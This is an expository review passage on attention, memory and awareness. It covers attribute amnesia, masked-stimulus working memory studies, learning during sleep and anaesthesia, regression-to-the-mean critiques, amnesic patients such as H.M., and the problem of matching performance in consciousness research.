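Distracting people during a memory test hardly affected what they could retrieve, but it impaired their memory for the words they encountered during that test. Attention therefore seems to matter whenever people form new memories, including while they are retrieving old ones.

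Attention also affects retrieval. In *Investigating effects of divided attention at test on memory accessibility and precision* (Ünver and Günseli, 2026), people learned the orientations of 180 pictured objects and later rotated each object to the angle they remembered. Their errors were larger on the half of trials where they had to search for a red star just before answering. The result held in two experiments with 44 people each. A test that scores answers only as right or wrong could easily miss this difference. Someone who seems to have forgotten an event may therefore have stored it but been too distracted to retrieve it.

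None of these experiments tried to eliminate attention. In *Effects of divided attention at encoding and retrieval*, Craik, Eftekhari and Binns (2018) asked 48 students to listen for runs of three odd digits. The students caught 96% of the runs when they did nothing else, but only 57% while learning words, so they were evidently sharing their attention between the two tasks. Such results show that people remember more when they attend more, but not what happens when they don't attend at all.

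### Pictures behind words

Researchers repeatedly found that people could not recognise items they had ignored in streams of pictures and words like those in Rees's scanning experiment. The researchers usually tested recognition by showing one item at a time and asking whether it was old or new. A cautious person may answer "new" despite a faint memory, just as a cautious person in an inattentional blindness experiment may deny noticing anything despite a faint impression.

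Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz (2017), in *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, used a forced choice to test memory for pictures. Forty people watched a stream of 128 pictures of objects, each shown for half a second with a red word printed over it, and pressed a button whenever a word was repeated. The whole stream ran twice. Afterwards they saw pairs of pictures and had to choose the one in each pair that had been in the stream. None of them had expected this test.

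Because half of all guesses are right in such a test, the researchers corrected the scores:

percentage remembered = 2 × percentage correct − 100

For example, someone who remembers half the pictures and guesses the rest will choose correctly 75% of the time, and the formula converts this to 50%. The wrong picture in each pair showed a different kind of object, another object of the same kind, or the same object in a different state or pose. The next-day scores cover only pictures that people had not seen in the first test.

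| Wrong picture | Remembered at once | Remembered after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Different object | 47.5% | 20.5% |
| Same kind of object | 24.8% | 8.3% |
| Same object, changed | 20.0% | 13.5% |

All six scores were reliably above zero. But "47.5% remembered" means that people chose correctly about 74% of the time, which they could also have done with a weak memory of nearly every picture. People said they had only guessed for 77% of their answers in the first test and 94.5% the next day, yet even those guesses were correct more often than chance.

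People caught 95% of the repeated words, and Kuhbandner and colleagues infer that they were fully focused on the words. But people might also score this well if the task was easy enough to leave some attention for the pictures, and the researchers did not compare this score with performance on the words alone. The pictures were also directly behind the words, so people could not attend to a word's location without also attending to the picture's. Kuhbandner and colleagues mention an experiment by Lavie and colleagues (2009) in which the attended items surrounded the pictures instead of covering them, and even a forced-choice test revealed no memory for the pictures.

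The memories lasted a day, but people may have stored separate features of a picture, such as its colours and edges, without combining them into an object. Kuhbandner and colleagues favour this explanation because many psychologists think that binding features together requires attention. It would also fit Rock and Gutman's claim that people did not perceive the ignored shapes as wholes.

People can retain something about an object without directing their attention at it. No experiment has removed attention completely, so it is unknown whether they can do so with no attention at all. The answer also depends on the kind of memory. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* (Wulff and Thomas, 2021) describes an experiment by Butler and Klein (2009) in which people were poor at recognising words they had ignored, yet having seen those words helped them to identify them later.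 It is therefore more plausible that attention is necessary for memories that people can recall or confidently recognise than for traces that only help them guess.

### A letter that people find but cannot name

In *Amnesia for Object Attributes*, the psychologists Hui Chen and Brad Wyble (2015) tested whether attention is sufficient for memory. People repeatedly used an attribute of an object, such as its colour or which letter it was, to find the object, but couldn't report that attribute when unexpectedly asked about it. Chen and Wyble call this attribute amnesia.

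*Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information compared to adults* sets out a version of the procedure step by step:

1. One letter and three digits appear around the centre of the screen for a quarter of a second. The letter is always A, B, D or E.
2. The participant says where the letter was. This happens in 11 trials.
3. In the twelfth trial, the participant first has to choose which of the four letters has just appeared.
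4. Four more trials follow with the same two questions, so the participant now knows what to expect.

People rarely got the letter's location wrong. But when they were unexpectedly asked which letter it was, their answers were "nearly at chance" (25%, with four letters to choose from), according to Wyble and Chen in *Psychologists found amnesia for object attributes*. People did much better once they expected the question, so the letter was large enough and shown for long enough to identify.

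Like most psychologists, Wyble and Chen had assumed that attention was the key to what people remember. They now suspect that expecting to need the information matters even more, especially when people do the same task repeatedly. In what may be a similar everyday case, Vendetti, Castel and Holyoak (2013) found that people who worked in a building remembered the layout of its lift buttons poorly, even though they had to find the right button whenever they used the lift.

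Yu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Does Attribute Amnesia Occur with the Presentation of Complex, Meaningful Stimuli?*, found attribute amnesia with complex pictures when the same targets were repeated, but not when each target appeared only once. Simple stimuli produced the effect even without repetition. *Attribute amnesia is greatly reduced with novel stimuli* also reports a smaller effect for stimuli people had not seen before. Familiarity could explain the difference. After 11 trials with the same four letters, all four feel familiar, so familiarity doesn't help people choose between them. If only one of several pictures has appeared before, people can pick the one that feels familiar.

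Sasin, Markov and Fougnie (2023), in *Meaningful objects avoid attribute amnesia due to incidental long-term memories*, made the memory test harder by offering very similar pictures. People could tell whether they had seen an apple or a pumpkin pie, but not whether it had been whole or cut. They had unintentionally stored some of what they saw, but not all of it.

### Never stored, or lost to the question?

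People may be unable to name the letter because they never put it into working memory, or because they stored it and discarded it once they knew where it was. Or the surprise question may have driven it out, because people have to read an unfamiliar question and look at other letters while trying to remember the right one. The improvement in later trials doesn't show which explanation is right, because people who expect the question will make a point of storing the letter and will also find the question less disruptive.

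To reduce interference, Kalisher (2016), in *Attribute amnesia or task-based interference?*, changed how participants reported the letter's location and identity. In his first experiment, he also made the letters and digits look more alike so that participants would have to attend more closely to which letter it was. They answered the surprise question well above chance. He then returned to Chen and Wyble's original letters and digits, expecting the amnesia to reappear, but participants still did well. Kalisher concludes that the original way of asking may have interfered with the answers. This was an undergraduate thesis with only two experiments, but it is a reason not to treat a wrong answer as proof that nothing was stored.

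Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dissociation of attention and working memory through inhibitory control*, scanned the brains of 49 people to look for the cause. During the scan, participants reported where a face appeared among other pictures, and were right 97.6% of the time. Only 24 of them chose correctly when first asked which face it had been, but at least 34 did in every later trial with this question.

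Before the surprise, people had more activity in the right supramarginal gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, and less in the anterior temporal lobes, which help to tell people's faces apart. A statistical model of how these regions influence each other suggested that the supramarginal gyrus was suppressing the anterior temporal lobes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the brain can keep attended information out of working memory, rather than storing it and then deleting it.

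The researchers also stimulated the supramarginal gyrus with a weak electric current while people did a related task, in which they had to judge whose face they saw but remember only its colour. When the current was meant to increase activity in the region, response times changed as the researchers expected if the brain was suppressing the face's identity more strongly. This is better evidence that the region plays a causal role than the scans alone, because the researchers controlled who received which kind of stimulation.

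The scans could also mean that people hadn't fully identified the face before the surprise question, so there was little for the brain to block. To find a face among other things, people need to know that it is a face, but not whose face it is. The brain area that responds to faces in general was equally active before and after the surprise, and only the areas that process identity were less active before it. Practice may also have contributed to the difference, because the question could surprise people only once, so the two conditions had to come in a fixed order.

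The same doubt applies to the letters. A person can tell that something is a letter without registering that it is a B, although someone who reads every day may find it hard not to register which letter it is. Chen and Wyble hold that the attribute had reached "a full state of conscious awareness" before they asked about it. The participants' accuracy shows that they used some information about the letter, but not exactly how much of it they experienced.

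Whichever explanation is right, people can attend to an object and still be unable to report its attributes a moment later. Attention is therefore not enough to make them remember everything about the object, but it may be enough to make them remember something, since they nearly always knew where the letter or face had been.

*Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information compared to adults* reports that children aged about five remember the surprise letter better than adults do. If adults forget the letter because they have learned to keep only what a task requires, attribute amnesia may be a by-product of using memory efficiently.

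### What people do with a word, and what happens later

Two people can attend equally to the same word and still remember it differently because they think about it differently. In experiments by Fergus Craik and Endel Tulving (1975), people answered a question about each word, such as whether it was in capital letters, rhymed with another word, or fitted into a sentence. They later remembered words best when the question had been about meaning. Psychologists call this an effect of depth of processing.

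Craik and colleagues used similar questions in their 2018 experiment. Before seeing each word, students read a question about its first letter, its rhyme or its associations. For "artist", the question about associations was whether the word was related to "picture". Questions about associations led to the best recall when the answer was "yes", but the kind of question made no reliable difference when the answer was "no". Thinking about a word's meaning therefore isn't enough by itself, and may help most when it connects the word with something that can later serve as a cue.

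Guez and Naveh-Benjamin conclude that shallower processing can't fully explain why divided attention harms memory. A distracted person may have no time to think about meaning, and Naveh-Benjamin, Craik and colleagues tested whether shifting attention to another task makes people process words less deeply. In the 2018 experiment, however, dividing attention while people learned the words reduced memory to a similar extent for all three kinds of question.

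People also remember many things they never meant to learn, and psychologists call this incidental learning. Neither Kuhbandner's participants nor Rock and Gutman's knew there would be a test. Delorme, Poncet and Fabre-Thorpe (2018), in *Briefly Flashed Scenes Can Be Stored in Long-Term Memory*, tested people on scenes that had appeared for 20 milliseconds at a time during an unrelated task, and found that such scenes can leave lasting memories. Intending to remember something may help mainly by changing what people attend to and how they think about it.

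This may still be consistent with attribute amnesia, where expecting a question makes such a difference. In those experiments, each letter is useful only for a moment and the same few letters keep returning, so people must remember which one appeared in that particular trial to answer correctly. Expecting a question may matter most when people would otherwise have no reason to keep one instance apart from the rest.

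Events after an experience can also affect how well people remember it. Joseph Dunsmoor and colleagues (2015) showed people pictures of animals and tools, then gave them electric shocks along with new pictures from one of the two categories. When tested hours later or the next day, people remembered the earlier pictures from that category better than those from the other. An immediate test showed no such benefit, which suggests that the shocks affected consolidation. Felix Kalbe and Lars Schwabe later looked for the effect in a series of experiments and did not find it reliably, so it may occur only under particular conditions. If the effect is real, attention during an experience cannot fully determine what people remember, because the shocks came after people had stopped looking at the earlier pictures.

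These findings favour the third claim, that attention raises the odds of remembering. The increase can be large. People needed only one look to remember a figure when they attended to it, but three when they didn't. How much attention helps also depends on how people think about the object and what they expect to need.

### How attention could affect encoding

Mariam Aly and Nicholas Turk-Browne (2016) studied how attention affects the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming memories of events. They scanned people looking at pictures of rooms with paintings on the walls. In some trials people attended to the layout of the room, and in others to the style of the painting. Each task produced a characteristic pattern of activity in the hippocampus, which the researchers used as a template.

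People then did the same tasks with new pictures, without being told to memorise them. In a later test, they remembered the relevant aspect of a picture better if their hippocampal activity while viewing it had been closer to the template for the task they were doing. For instance, someone was more likely to remember the layout of a room if her hippocampal activity had been close to the "layout" template when she saw it. Aly and Turk-Browne did not find this relationship in the visual areas they examined.

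So attention may prepare the hippocampus to store one aspect of a scene rather than another, as well as strengthening the signals that reach it. This would help explain why people looking at the same picture remember different things about it. But the evidence is correlational. Some pictures may have engaged people more, which could have separately brought hippocampal activity closer to the template and improved memory.

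The proposal is compatible with the one by Liu and colleagues. The hippocampus may favour the information a task requires, while other regions keep out information that people have used but no longer need. Both proposals concern what happens to information after it reaches the brain's perceptual areas, so both could be true even if people experience more than they store.

### From missing memories to missing experiences

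If Chen and Wyble are right that people experienced the letter, then someone can attend to a thing, experience it and use it, yet be unable to report it moments later. That makes inattentional amnesia seem less strange, because people who can forget a letter they were looking for may also forget a figure that had nothing to do with their task.

The letter appeared for a quarter of a second in a display much like the previous 11, while the gorilla was a unique, moving figure that stayed in view for several seconds. The limits of attribute amnesia suggest that people are more likely to remember something new and meaningful. But viewers had to find the letter, while they didn't need to attend to the gorilla.

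Failure to remember is therefore weak evidence that there was no experience, even when the test is immediate. But attribute amnesia is not evidence that viewers experienced the gorilla. Chen and Wyble had independent grounds for thinking that people saw the letter, because people kept reporting where it was. Viewers who deny seeing the gorilla give no comparable sign of having seen it. Anyone who thinks these viewers never experienced the gorilla needs evidence from while it was visible, such as Ward and Scholl's finding that some people don't press a key to report an unexpected object even while it is still on the screen.

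## Memory without awareness, and awareness without lasting memory

If people can forget a letter they were looking for just a moment earlier, memory and experience may separate even further, so that someone remembers something she never experienced or keeps no lasting memory of something she did experience. Psychologists have looked for memory without experience by showing people stimuli too brief to see, and by playing sounds to people who are asleep or anaesthetised. The evidence for experience without lasting memory comes mainly from patients with brain damage and patients having surgery.

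### Keeping an unseen pattern in mind

Most theories assume that working memory handles only what people are conscious of. To test this, Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto (2011), in *Working memory without consciousness*, briefly showed people a patch of stripes and hid it with a mask. After a delay, a clearly visible patch appeared, and participants said whether its stripes leaned clockwise or anticlockwise compared with the first. They also rated how well they had seen the first patch, from 1 (not at all) to 4. *Working Memory and Consciousness* adds that the delay lasted up to five seconds in some of the four experiments, and that some included a visible distractor after the hidden patch. In all four, when participants rated the first patch 1, they still answered correctly more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

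The effect is small. Gambarota, Luria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Unconscious*, expected about 58% accuracy based on Soto's work and found 56% in their own version. Soto has since repeated his experiment with Miguel Vadillo and David Shanks, two critics of claims about unconscious learning. Vadillo, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*, tested 531 people in 19 laboratories, with 720 trials each and a two-second delay. People answered correctly on 55% of the trials where a patch appeared but they said they had not seen it.

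Even if nobody saw the patch, the memory of it may have been conscious. A participant who saw nothing might immediately guess that the stripes leaned left, and then consciously remember her guess. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* tested for this in a different task, where people reported the position of a hidden target. For targets they had not seen, they chose the right position 25.6% of the time, against 5% by chance, and they could still do this after four seconds. The researchers found no sign that people were remembering an early guess, or that they had misreported what they saw. Later, in *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019) asked 38 people to retain two positions and their order for two and a half seconds, and concluded that people can do this without seeing either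 position.

Some critics attribute Soto's result to the "fragile" memory that Landman and Sligte studied with rectangles, because accuracy did not fall even after five seconds. But new items in the same place erase fragile memory, so if Soto's distractors appeared where the patch had been, they should have erased any fragile memory of the patch.

Gambarota and colleagues looked for the memory in brain activity. They showed a patch for 33 milliseconds, a mask for 350 and then a blank screen for 900. While people hold objects from one side of a display in working memory, electrodes at the back of the head record a lasting voltage difference between the two sides of the head. Fourteen of the 24 participants had enough usable trials for this analysis. When participants had not seen the orientation, the difference averaged −0.80 microvolts before correct answers and 0.16 before wrong ones. The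 researchers infer that the brain was actively maintaining the unseen orientation.

Two of their other results make this doubtful. These 14 people were right on only 54% of the unseen trials, which could easily be luck. The voltage difference also appeared, at −0.54 microvolts, on trials with a mask but no patch, when there was no orientation to remember. It may reflect attention to one side of the screen.

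### Word pairs behind masks and during sleep

Katharina Henke's group at the University of Bern studies memories that last much longer and link one thing to another. *Hippocampus Is Place of Interaction between Unconscious and Conscious Memories* describes the usual procedure. Participants watch a flickering stream of black-and-white patterns and respond to occasional lines. A face paired with an occupation is hidden among the patterns and appears twelve times in a trial, for about 17 milliseconds each time. Later the participants make decisions about people whose faces they can see clearly.

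*Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* reports that one or two such trials influenced decisions up to half an hour later. It also describes an experiment in which, after hidden presentations of the foreign word "gumpel" with "dog", participants could tell better than chance that "gumpel = hound" was a correct translation and "gumpel = spear" was not. They had seen neither pairing before, so they seem to have linked "gumpel" to the meaning of "dog" and not just to the look of the word. The researchers favour the same explanation for the decisions about faces, but they concede that those might be due to priming alone, in which one encounter with a stimulus makes it easier to process the next time.

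The group also checks whether participants could have seen the hidden words. In *Detecting Analogies Unconsciously*, hidden word pairs affected later judgements about how well visible pairs fitted together. The researchers then told the 57 participants about the hidden words and asked them to pick out those words. Participants averaged 14.98 correct answers, where guessing would give 15. The spread of the scores puts the true average between about 14.4 and 15.6, so participants as a whole could see very little, if anything, of the hidden words.

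These memories may also improve over time. Pacozzi, Knüsel and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse forgetting in unconscious episodic memory*, showed people cartoon clips behind weak or strong masks and tested their memory immediately, after three minutes and after ten hours. Between three minutes and ten hours, accuracy fell by 25% for clips that people had consciously seen but rose for the hidden clips. The hidden memories may have needed time to consolidate, but when scores are close to chance, a rise can also be due to sampling error.

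In the sleep experiments, the researchers play an invented word together with a real one during slow-wave sleep, when activity across the cortex rises and falls about once a second. *Episodic long-term memory formation during slow-wave sleep* timed the words to the peaks or troughs of these waves. A day and a half later, sleepers who had heard a pair in a trough assigned the invented word to the right category, such as animal or tool, more often than chance. The brain seems to link the two words about half a second after they begin, when a trough has given way to a peak. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers played the two words one after the other, and learning depended on a peak during the second word.

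Koroma, Elbaz and colleagues (2022) obtained a similar result in *Learning New Vocabulary Implicitly During Sleep Transfers With Cross-Modal Generalization Into Wakefulness*. They played Japanese words to 22 sleepers along with sounds that indicated their meaning, such as a bark for "dog". After waking, the participants could match the words to pictures, although they were unaware of knowing anything about them. Evidence from another group is useful because most of the research on such links comes from Henke's laboratory. But the sleepers may still have experienced the words, since people woken from slow-wave sleep sometimes report dreams, and a sleeper could hear a word and forget it by morning.

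### Learning under anaesthesia

Early claims about learning under anaesthesia relied on hypnosis. *Unconscious knowledge* describes an experiment by the anaesthetist Bernard Levinson with ten patients. While they were under general anaesthesia, the anaesthetist announced that their lips were much too blue and that he would give more oxygen. A month later, under hypnosis, four of them repeated his words almost exactly, and another four vaguely remembered someone talking. Researchers have since largely abandoned hypnosis as a test of memory because its effects vary widely and are poorly understood.

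Kalman Katlowitz and colleagues (2026) used fine probes to record from neurons in the hippocampus of patients having surgery for epilepsy. There were seven patients, according to Isaacs-Thomas (2026) in *ICYMI*. The team played the patients a repeated tone with an occasional different one. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain*, the neurons distinguished the odd tones from the others, and improved as the session went on. The team also played short stories and found that the neurons' activity carried information about the words.

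The improvement shows that activity in the hippocampus can adapt to a pattern of sounds within minutes, without the patient being awake. This is a modest kind of learning, because neurons that respond less and less to a repeated sound will make a rare one stand out more, even without memory of any particular tone. To show that the patients had formed lasting memories, researchers would need to find some effect on the patients' behavior after they woke up. The response to the stories is evidence that the hippocampus processed language, but not that it stored the words.

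### How weak tests and selection create false effects

Claims about memory without awareness depend on showing that people were unaware. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) argues that the usual tests of awareness are too weak to show this. He, Vadillo and a colleague combined 67 experiments in which people had learned to find a target faster when the items around it were in an arrangement they had seen before. Individually, the tests had found no significant awareness of the repeated arrangements, but the pooled scores were slightly above chance (by 0.16 standard deviations). The average test had a power of about 0.2, so it would have detected awareness of the expected size only one time in five.

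Shanks also reports that he and his colleagues tried hard but failed to reproduce Butler and Klein's finding that ignored items can leave an implicit memory when people do not recognise them.

Some researchers accept that a group was partly aware, and so analyse only the people who scored at chance on the awareness test. This creates a different problem, regression to the mean. Suppose 100 people each answer ten two-choice questions about a masked word. They all see the word faintly, well enough to get 60% right on average. Through bad luck, about 37 of them will score five or less, which looks like guessing. A researcher who selects these 37 as "unaware" and finds that they remember the word will think she has found memory without awareness. But if they took the test again, they would average six out of ten, like everyone else.

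Shanks demonstrates the same effect with a simulation in which each person has a single quantity of knowledge, S, which averages 1. It determines both performance and measured awareness, apart from random noise:

performance = 100 × S + 30 × noise

awareness = 0.3 × S + noise

People with no knowledge would average zero on both measures, so the model contains no unconscious memory. Yet among 200 simulated people, those whose awareness score was zero or below averaged 64 on performance, compared with 101 for the whole group. In general, if r is the correlation between the two measures and z is a person's distance from the average in standard deviations, the expected performance is

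z(performance) = r × z(awareness)

In this simulation, the correlation between awareness and performance was 0.28. The quarter of people with the lowest awareness scores were about 1.3 standard deviations below average on awareness, but the formula predicts that they would be only 0.36 standard deviations below average on performance.

The same thing happens when researchers select trials, as Soto did. A participant might see the patch in 100 trials and get 90% of them right, and see nothing in another 100 and get 50% right. If she presses the wrong rating key in one trial out of ten, the trials she rates as unseen will consist of 90 in which she saw nothing and 10 in which she saw the patch. She will be right in 45 of the 90 and 9 of the 10, or 54% altogether, nearly the accuracy that the 19 laboratories found.

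### Attempts to answer the objection

Critics of Soto's work said experimenters must make sure people have no sensitivity to the hidden patch. Soto and Silvanto (2016), in *Is conscious awareness needed for all working memory processes?*, replied that some existing experiments already met this standard. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, agreed that measures of awareness are often unreliable and proposed a new test to tell real effects from regression to the mean. Stockart, Schreiber and 30 co-authors (2024) drew up ten recommendations, and almost all of these researchers agreed that studies should examine how misclassified trials could have affected their results.

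In *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) think this does not go far enough, and that researchers should stop selecting "unseen" trials altogether. They argue that a rating of 1 depends on where a person sets her criterion, and report data in which people were quite sensitive to stimuli they gave the lowest rating. They recommend looking for cases in which the effect of a stimulus grows while its visibility falls. For example, a masked shape can affect response speed more when the mask comes later, even if the delay makes the shape harder to identify. Residual awareness can't explain this, since awareness is lower when the effect is larger. But their examples concern reactions, eye movements and similar responses, and nobody has yet shown such a pattern for memories lasting minutes or hours.

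The large replication of Soto's experiment used another method, which Shanks had mentioned in his critique. People varied in how well they could tell whether there had been a patch at all, and those who were better at this also judged the stripes more accurately (r = 0.23). The researchers fitted a line to these data and estimated that someone with no sensitivity to the patch would judge the stripes with 52.1% accuracy, still above chance. So only about three of the five percentage points by which people beat guessing were associated with their ability to detect the patch.

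Measurement error could produce even this remaining effect, because noise in the sensitivity scores flattens the line and so raises the estimate at zero sensitivity. But noise would have to have reduced the slope by roughly two fifths to raise that estimate from 50% to 52.1%. Vadillo and colleagues report that their measures were highly reliable, so an error that large is unlikely, though Yaron and colleagues warn that reliability can be a poor guide to the errors in measures of awareness. FORRT's *Working memory without consciousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". The replication supports a real effect of about two extra correct answers in a hundred, much less than the original experiments suggested.

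### People who cannot form new memories

The evidence for experience without lasting memory is more robust. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed most of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. until his death in 2008, then formed almost no new memories that he could recall. The psychologist Brenda Milner studied him for decades, but he never learned who she was.

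He could still hold a conversation, follow instructions and repeat a short string of digits. Milner once found that he had kept the number 584 in mind for 15 minutes by inventing a way to rehearse it. A minute after he stopped, he had forgotten both the number and the task. Over three days, he also got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. So he retained some implicit memory, but little or no explicit memory of what had happened to him.

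Hardly anyone doubts that Molaison had experiences. He talked about what was in front of him, complained of discomfort and described his own condition, saying "Every day is alone in itself." If forgetting a conversation meant that he had never experienced it, then whether he had an experience at noon would depend on what his brain did that afternoon.

The British musician Clive Wearing, who lost his memory after a brain infection in 1985, shows how misleading a person's later testimony can be. He repeatedly wrote in his diary that he had just woken up for the first time, and crossed out the earlier entries that said the same. He recognised his own handwriting but insisted that he had not been conscious when he wrote them. His wife and doctors had seen him awake and talking, but from his account alone they would have concluded that he had experienced nothing until that moment.

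### Squeezing a hand during an operation

Anaesthesia can produce a similar loss of memory in people with healthy brains. Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so they could not signal even if they were awake. In the isolated forearm technique, which the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced in 1977, a tight cuff around one arm keeps the drug out of the hand, and someone then asks the patient to squeeze with that hand.

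In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and colleagues used this technique with 260 patients just after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve (4.6%) squeezed when asked, and five of these squeezed again to indicate that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2023), Richard Lennertz, Sanders and colleagues studied 338 patients aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11%) responded.

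The anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit has questioned whether such patients are conscious in the ordinary way. We might expect someone who wakes up during surgery to use the free hand to attract attention, but these patients rarely do, and he suggests that they may be in an unusual, detached state. But a patient who squeezes once for yes and again for pain has understood speech and used information about her own body to answer. A reflex could produce one squeeze but would not distinguish between the questions. Outside surgery, most people would take the same response as good evidence of experience.

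These patients also complicate the research on learning under anaesthesia. Levinson did not use the isolated forearm technique, so some of his patients may have been awake when they heard that their lips were blue. If so, they kept some trace of an experience, and their results do not show memory without experience. The seven patients with probes in the hippocampus were probably unconscious, since most anaesthetised people do not respond even just after intubation, but a lack of response does not prove that a patient is unconscious.

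### Seconds and fractions of a second

The cases of Molaison and the patients who squeezed are strong evidence that people can have experiences without forming lasting explicit memories of them. The evidence that people can encode things they never experienced is weaker, because it consists of small effects in forced-choice tests and associations that people don't know they have. Nobody has shown that a person can recall, as an event in her past, something she never experienced.

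Neither finding shows whether an experience can vanish within a fraction of a second. Molaison could remember the beginning of a sentence until he reached the end, and an anaesthetised patient has to hold a request in mind long enough to obey it. Both had working memory and access to what they experienced. A viewer who experienced the gorilla but lost the experience before it reached working memory would have had no working memory of it and no access to it, so amnesic and anaesthetised patients are not models for that case.

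Such rapid forgetting could also have happened in the experiments with hidden patches. Gambarota's participants rated a patch only after the delay and after judging its orientation, more than a second after it had gone. Someone who had glimpsed the stripes and then forgotten seeing them would have given the patch a 1. Her correct answer about its orientation would then look like memory without experience, even though she had seen the stripes.

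## What awareness changes in the use of information

Even if people can retain information about things they never experienced, experience might still change what they can do with that information. To find out, researchers compare how people use a stimulus when they are aware of it and when they are not. The comparison is rarely fair, because a stimulus that people fail to see usually also gives the brain less information. If people learn nothing from a faint word they did not see, the cause may be the missing experience, the missing access (which Block warned against overlooking) or the faintness of the word.

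### The matching problem

The philosopher Matthias Michel argues in *Consciousness Doesn't Do That* (2026) that this problem affects most research on what consciousness does. His concern is signal strength, meaning how well a person can tell a feature apart from the alternatives, not how physically intense it is. Schwitzgebel accepts much of Michel's case in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026) but disputes the remedy, and Michel replied in the comments.

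Michel compares the usual experiments to studying conscious vision by asking people to close their eyes on some trials. Every use of vision would seem to require consciousness, although the experimenter had compared vision with no vision. He says he could easily design an experiment that found no unconscious Pavlovian conditioning (learning that one event signals another) by making the stimulus barely visible and following it with a strong mask. Yet there is good evidence that such conditioning occurs unconsciously.

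To address this, researchers match performance by adjusting the stimuli until people do equally well on a simple task in two conditions, even though they report seeing the stimulus much more often in one. If people can then do something else better in that condition, poorer information in the other is a less likely explanation.

Schwitzgebel objects that matching can remove part of what researchers want to study. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether height helps in basketball while holding bone length constant. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, so she compares the same players at both times. Their height varies while their bone length stays the same, but the comparison excludes most of the effect of height. Similarly, being able to tell stimuli apart may be part of consciousness. On the workspace theory, information is conscious when many brain systems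 can use it, and telling stimuli apart is one such use.

Michel replies that workspace theorists cannot say people need the workspace to tell stimuli apart, because then nobody could do so unconsciously. He also proposes a weaker requirement, that experimenters at least make sure some usable vision remains in the "unconscious" condition, and Schwitzgebel largely agrees. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who also recommends matching, adds that blindsight is unlike a centimetre of extra height, because patients can deny seeing things they identify correctly 80–90% of the time.

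Schwitzgebel's objection matters most when a matched comparison finds no difference, because too much matching would tend to hide an effect of awareness. A difference that remains despite matching is harder to dismiss.

Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, searched for experiments that deal with the matching problem, either by equating performance or by producing a pattern of results that signal strength alone would not easily explain. They found only three main cases. They use "awareness" for whatever conscious status an experiment measures, which could be experience or access.

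### Motion too weak to see

*Greater disruption due to failure of inhibitory control on an ambiguous distractor* (Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe, 2006) reports an experiment in which people had to identify two digits in a rapid stream of letters while dots moved in the background. Some of the dots moved in the same direction and the rest randomly. The background was irrelevant to the task, so one might expect stronger motion to be more distracting.

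Instead, performance fell sharply when only 5% of the dots moved together and recovered as the proportion rose. At 20%, the motion did not detectably impair performance. A separate test had shown that people could not tell the direction of the motion at 5% but could at higher proportions. When the researchers lowered the contrast of the dots, more dots had to move together before people could tell the direction, and the proportion that disrupted performance most also rose. With the weak motion, brain scans showed more activity in the visual cortex and less in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps to control attention. Tsushima and colleagues concluded that the weak motion disrupted performance because it did not trigger the control that would have suppressed it.

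This rules out the simplest explanation based on signal strength, that people are affected more by whatever gives them more information. But Thorat and Chopra point out that a stronger signal might separately cause both awareness and suppression, in which case awareness would not be what makes suppression possible. The separate test also measured which motion people could see, not which they noticed while busy with the letters. Like the people who missed the gorilla, they may have been inattentionally blind to the strong motion, and suppressed it anyway.

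Other experiments suggest the same thing, but they do not ensure that people have the same information with and without awareness. McCormick (1997) told people that a target would usually appear on the opposite side from a cue. When they saw the cue, they identified targets faster on the opposite side. When they missed it, they were faster on the cue's own side. They may have needed awareness to use what they had been told, or they may have had a better idea of where the cue was when they saw it.

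### GY's bets

GY, the blindsight patient whose attention Kentridge and colleagues studied, has extensive damage to his left primary visual cortex, so his blind field is on the right. Persaud and colleagues (2011) showed him a vertical and a horizontal grating, one above the other, and asked which was on top. They made the gratings in his sighted field much fainter so that he did about equally well on both sides. In some blocks he also said whether he had seen the gratings, and in others he could either bet money on his answer or take a 50:50 coin flip.

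| | Sighted field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 79% |
| Gratings he reported seeing | 43% | 3% |
| Answers he staked money on | 66% | 69% |
| Correlation between staking money and being right | 0.52 | 0.30 |

He was equally willing to bet in both fields, but he chose his bets better in the sighted one. If the correlations describe individual trials, he was right in the sighted field about 92% of the time when he staked money and 45% when he took the coin flip. In the blind field, the figures would be about 87% and 61%, so he would have taken the coin flip on many trials in which his own answer was the better bet. Thorat and Chopra conclude that awareness is associated with better metacognition, the ability to judge how well one is doing.

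That conclusion rests mainly on evidence from one man with an unusual brain and the assumption that equal scores mean equal information. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, question this assumption. Two conditions can produce the same score through different combinations of visual information, and some of that information may affect confidence more than accuracy. A faint grating seen with healthy cortex and a strong one processed without it could easily differ in this way.

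Researchers also dispute whether people with blindsight lack experience of what they correctly guess. Phillips and others argue that blindsight is degraded conscious vision, and that patients deny seeing anything because their criterion for saying "yes" is cautious. Kim and Chong report that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose between four levels of clarity instead of "seen" and "not seen". They think that researchers have overestimated how common blindsight is, but do not deny that it exists. If GY's blindsight is degraded conscious vision, the experiment compares strong experience in one field with weak experience in the other.

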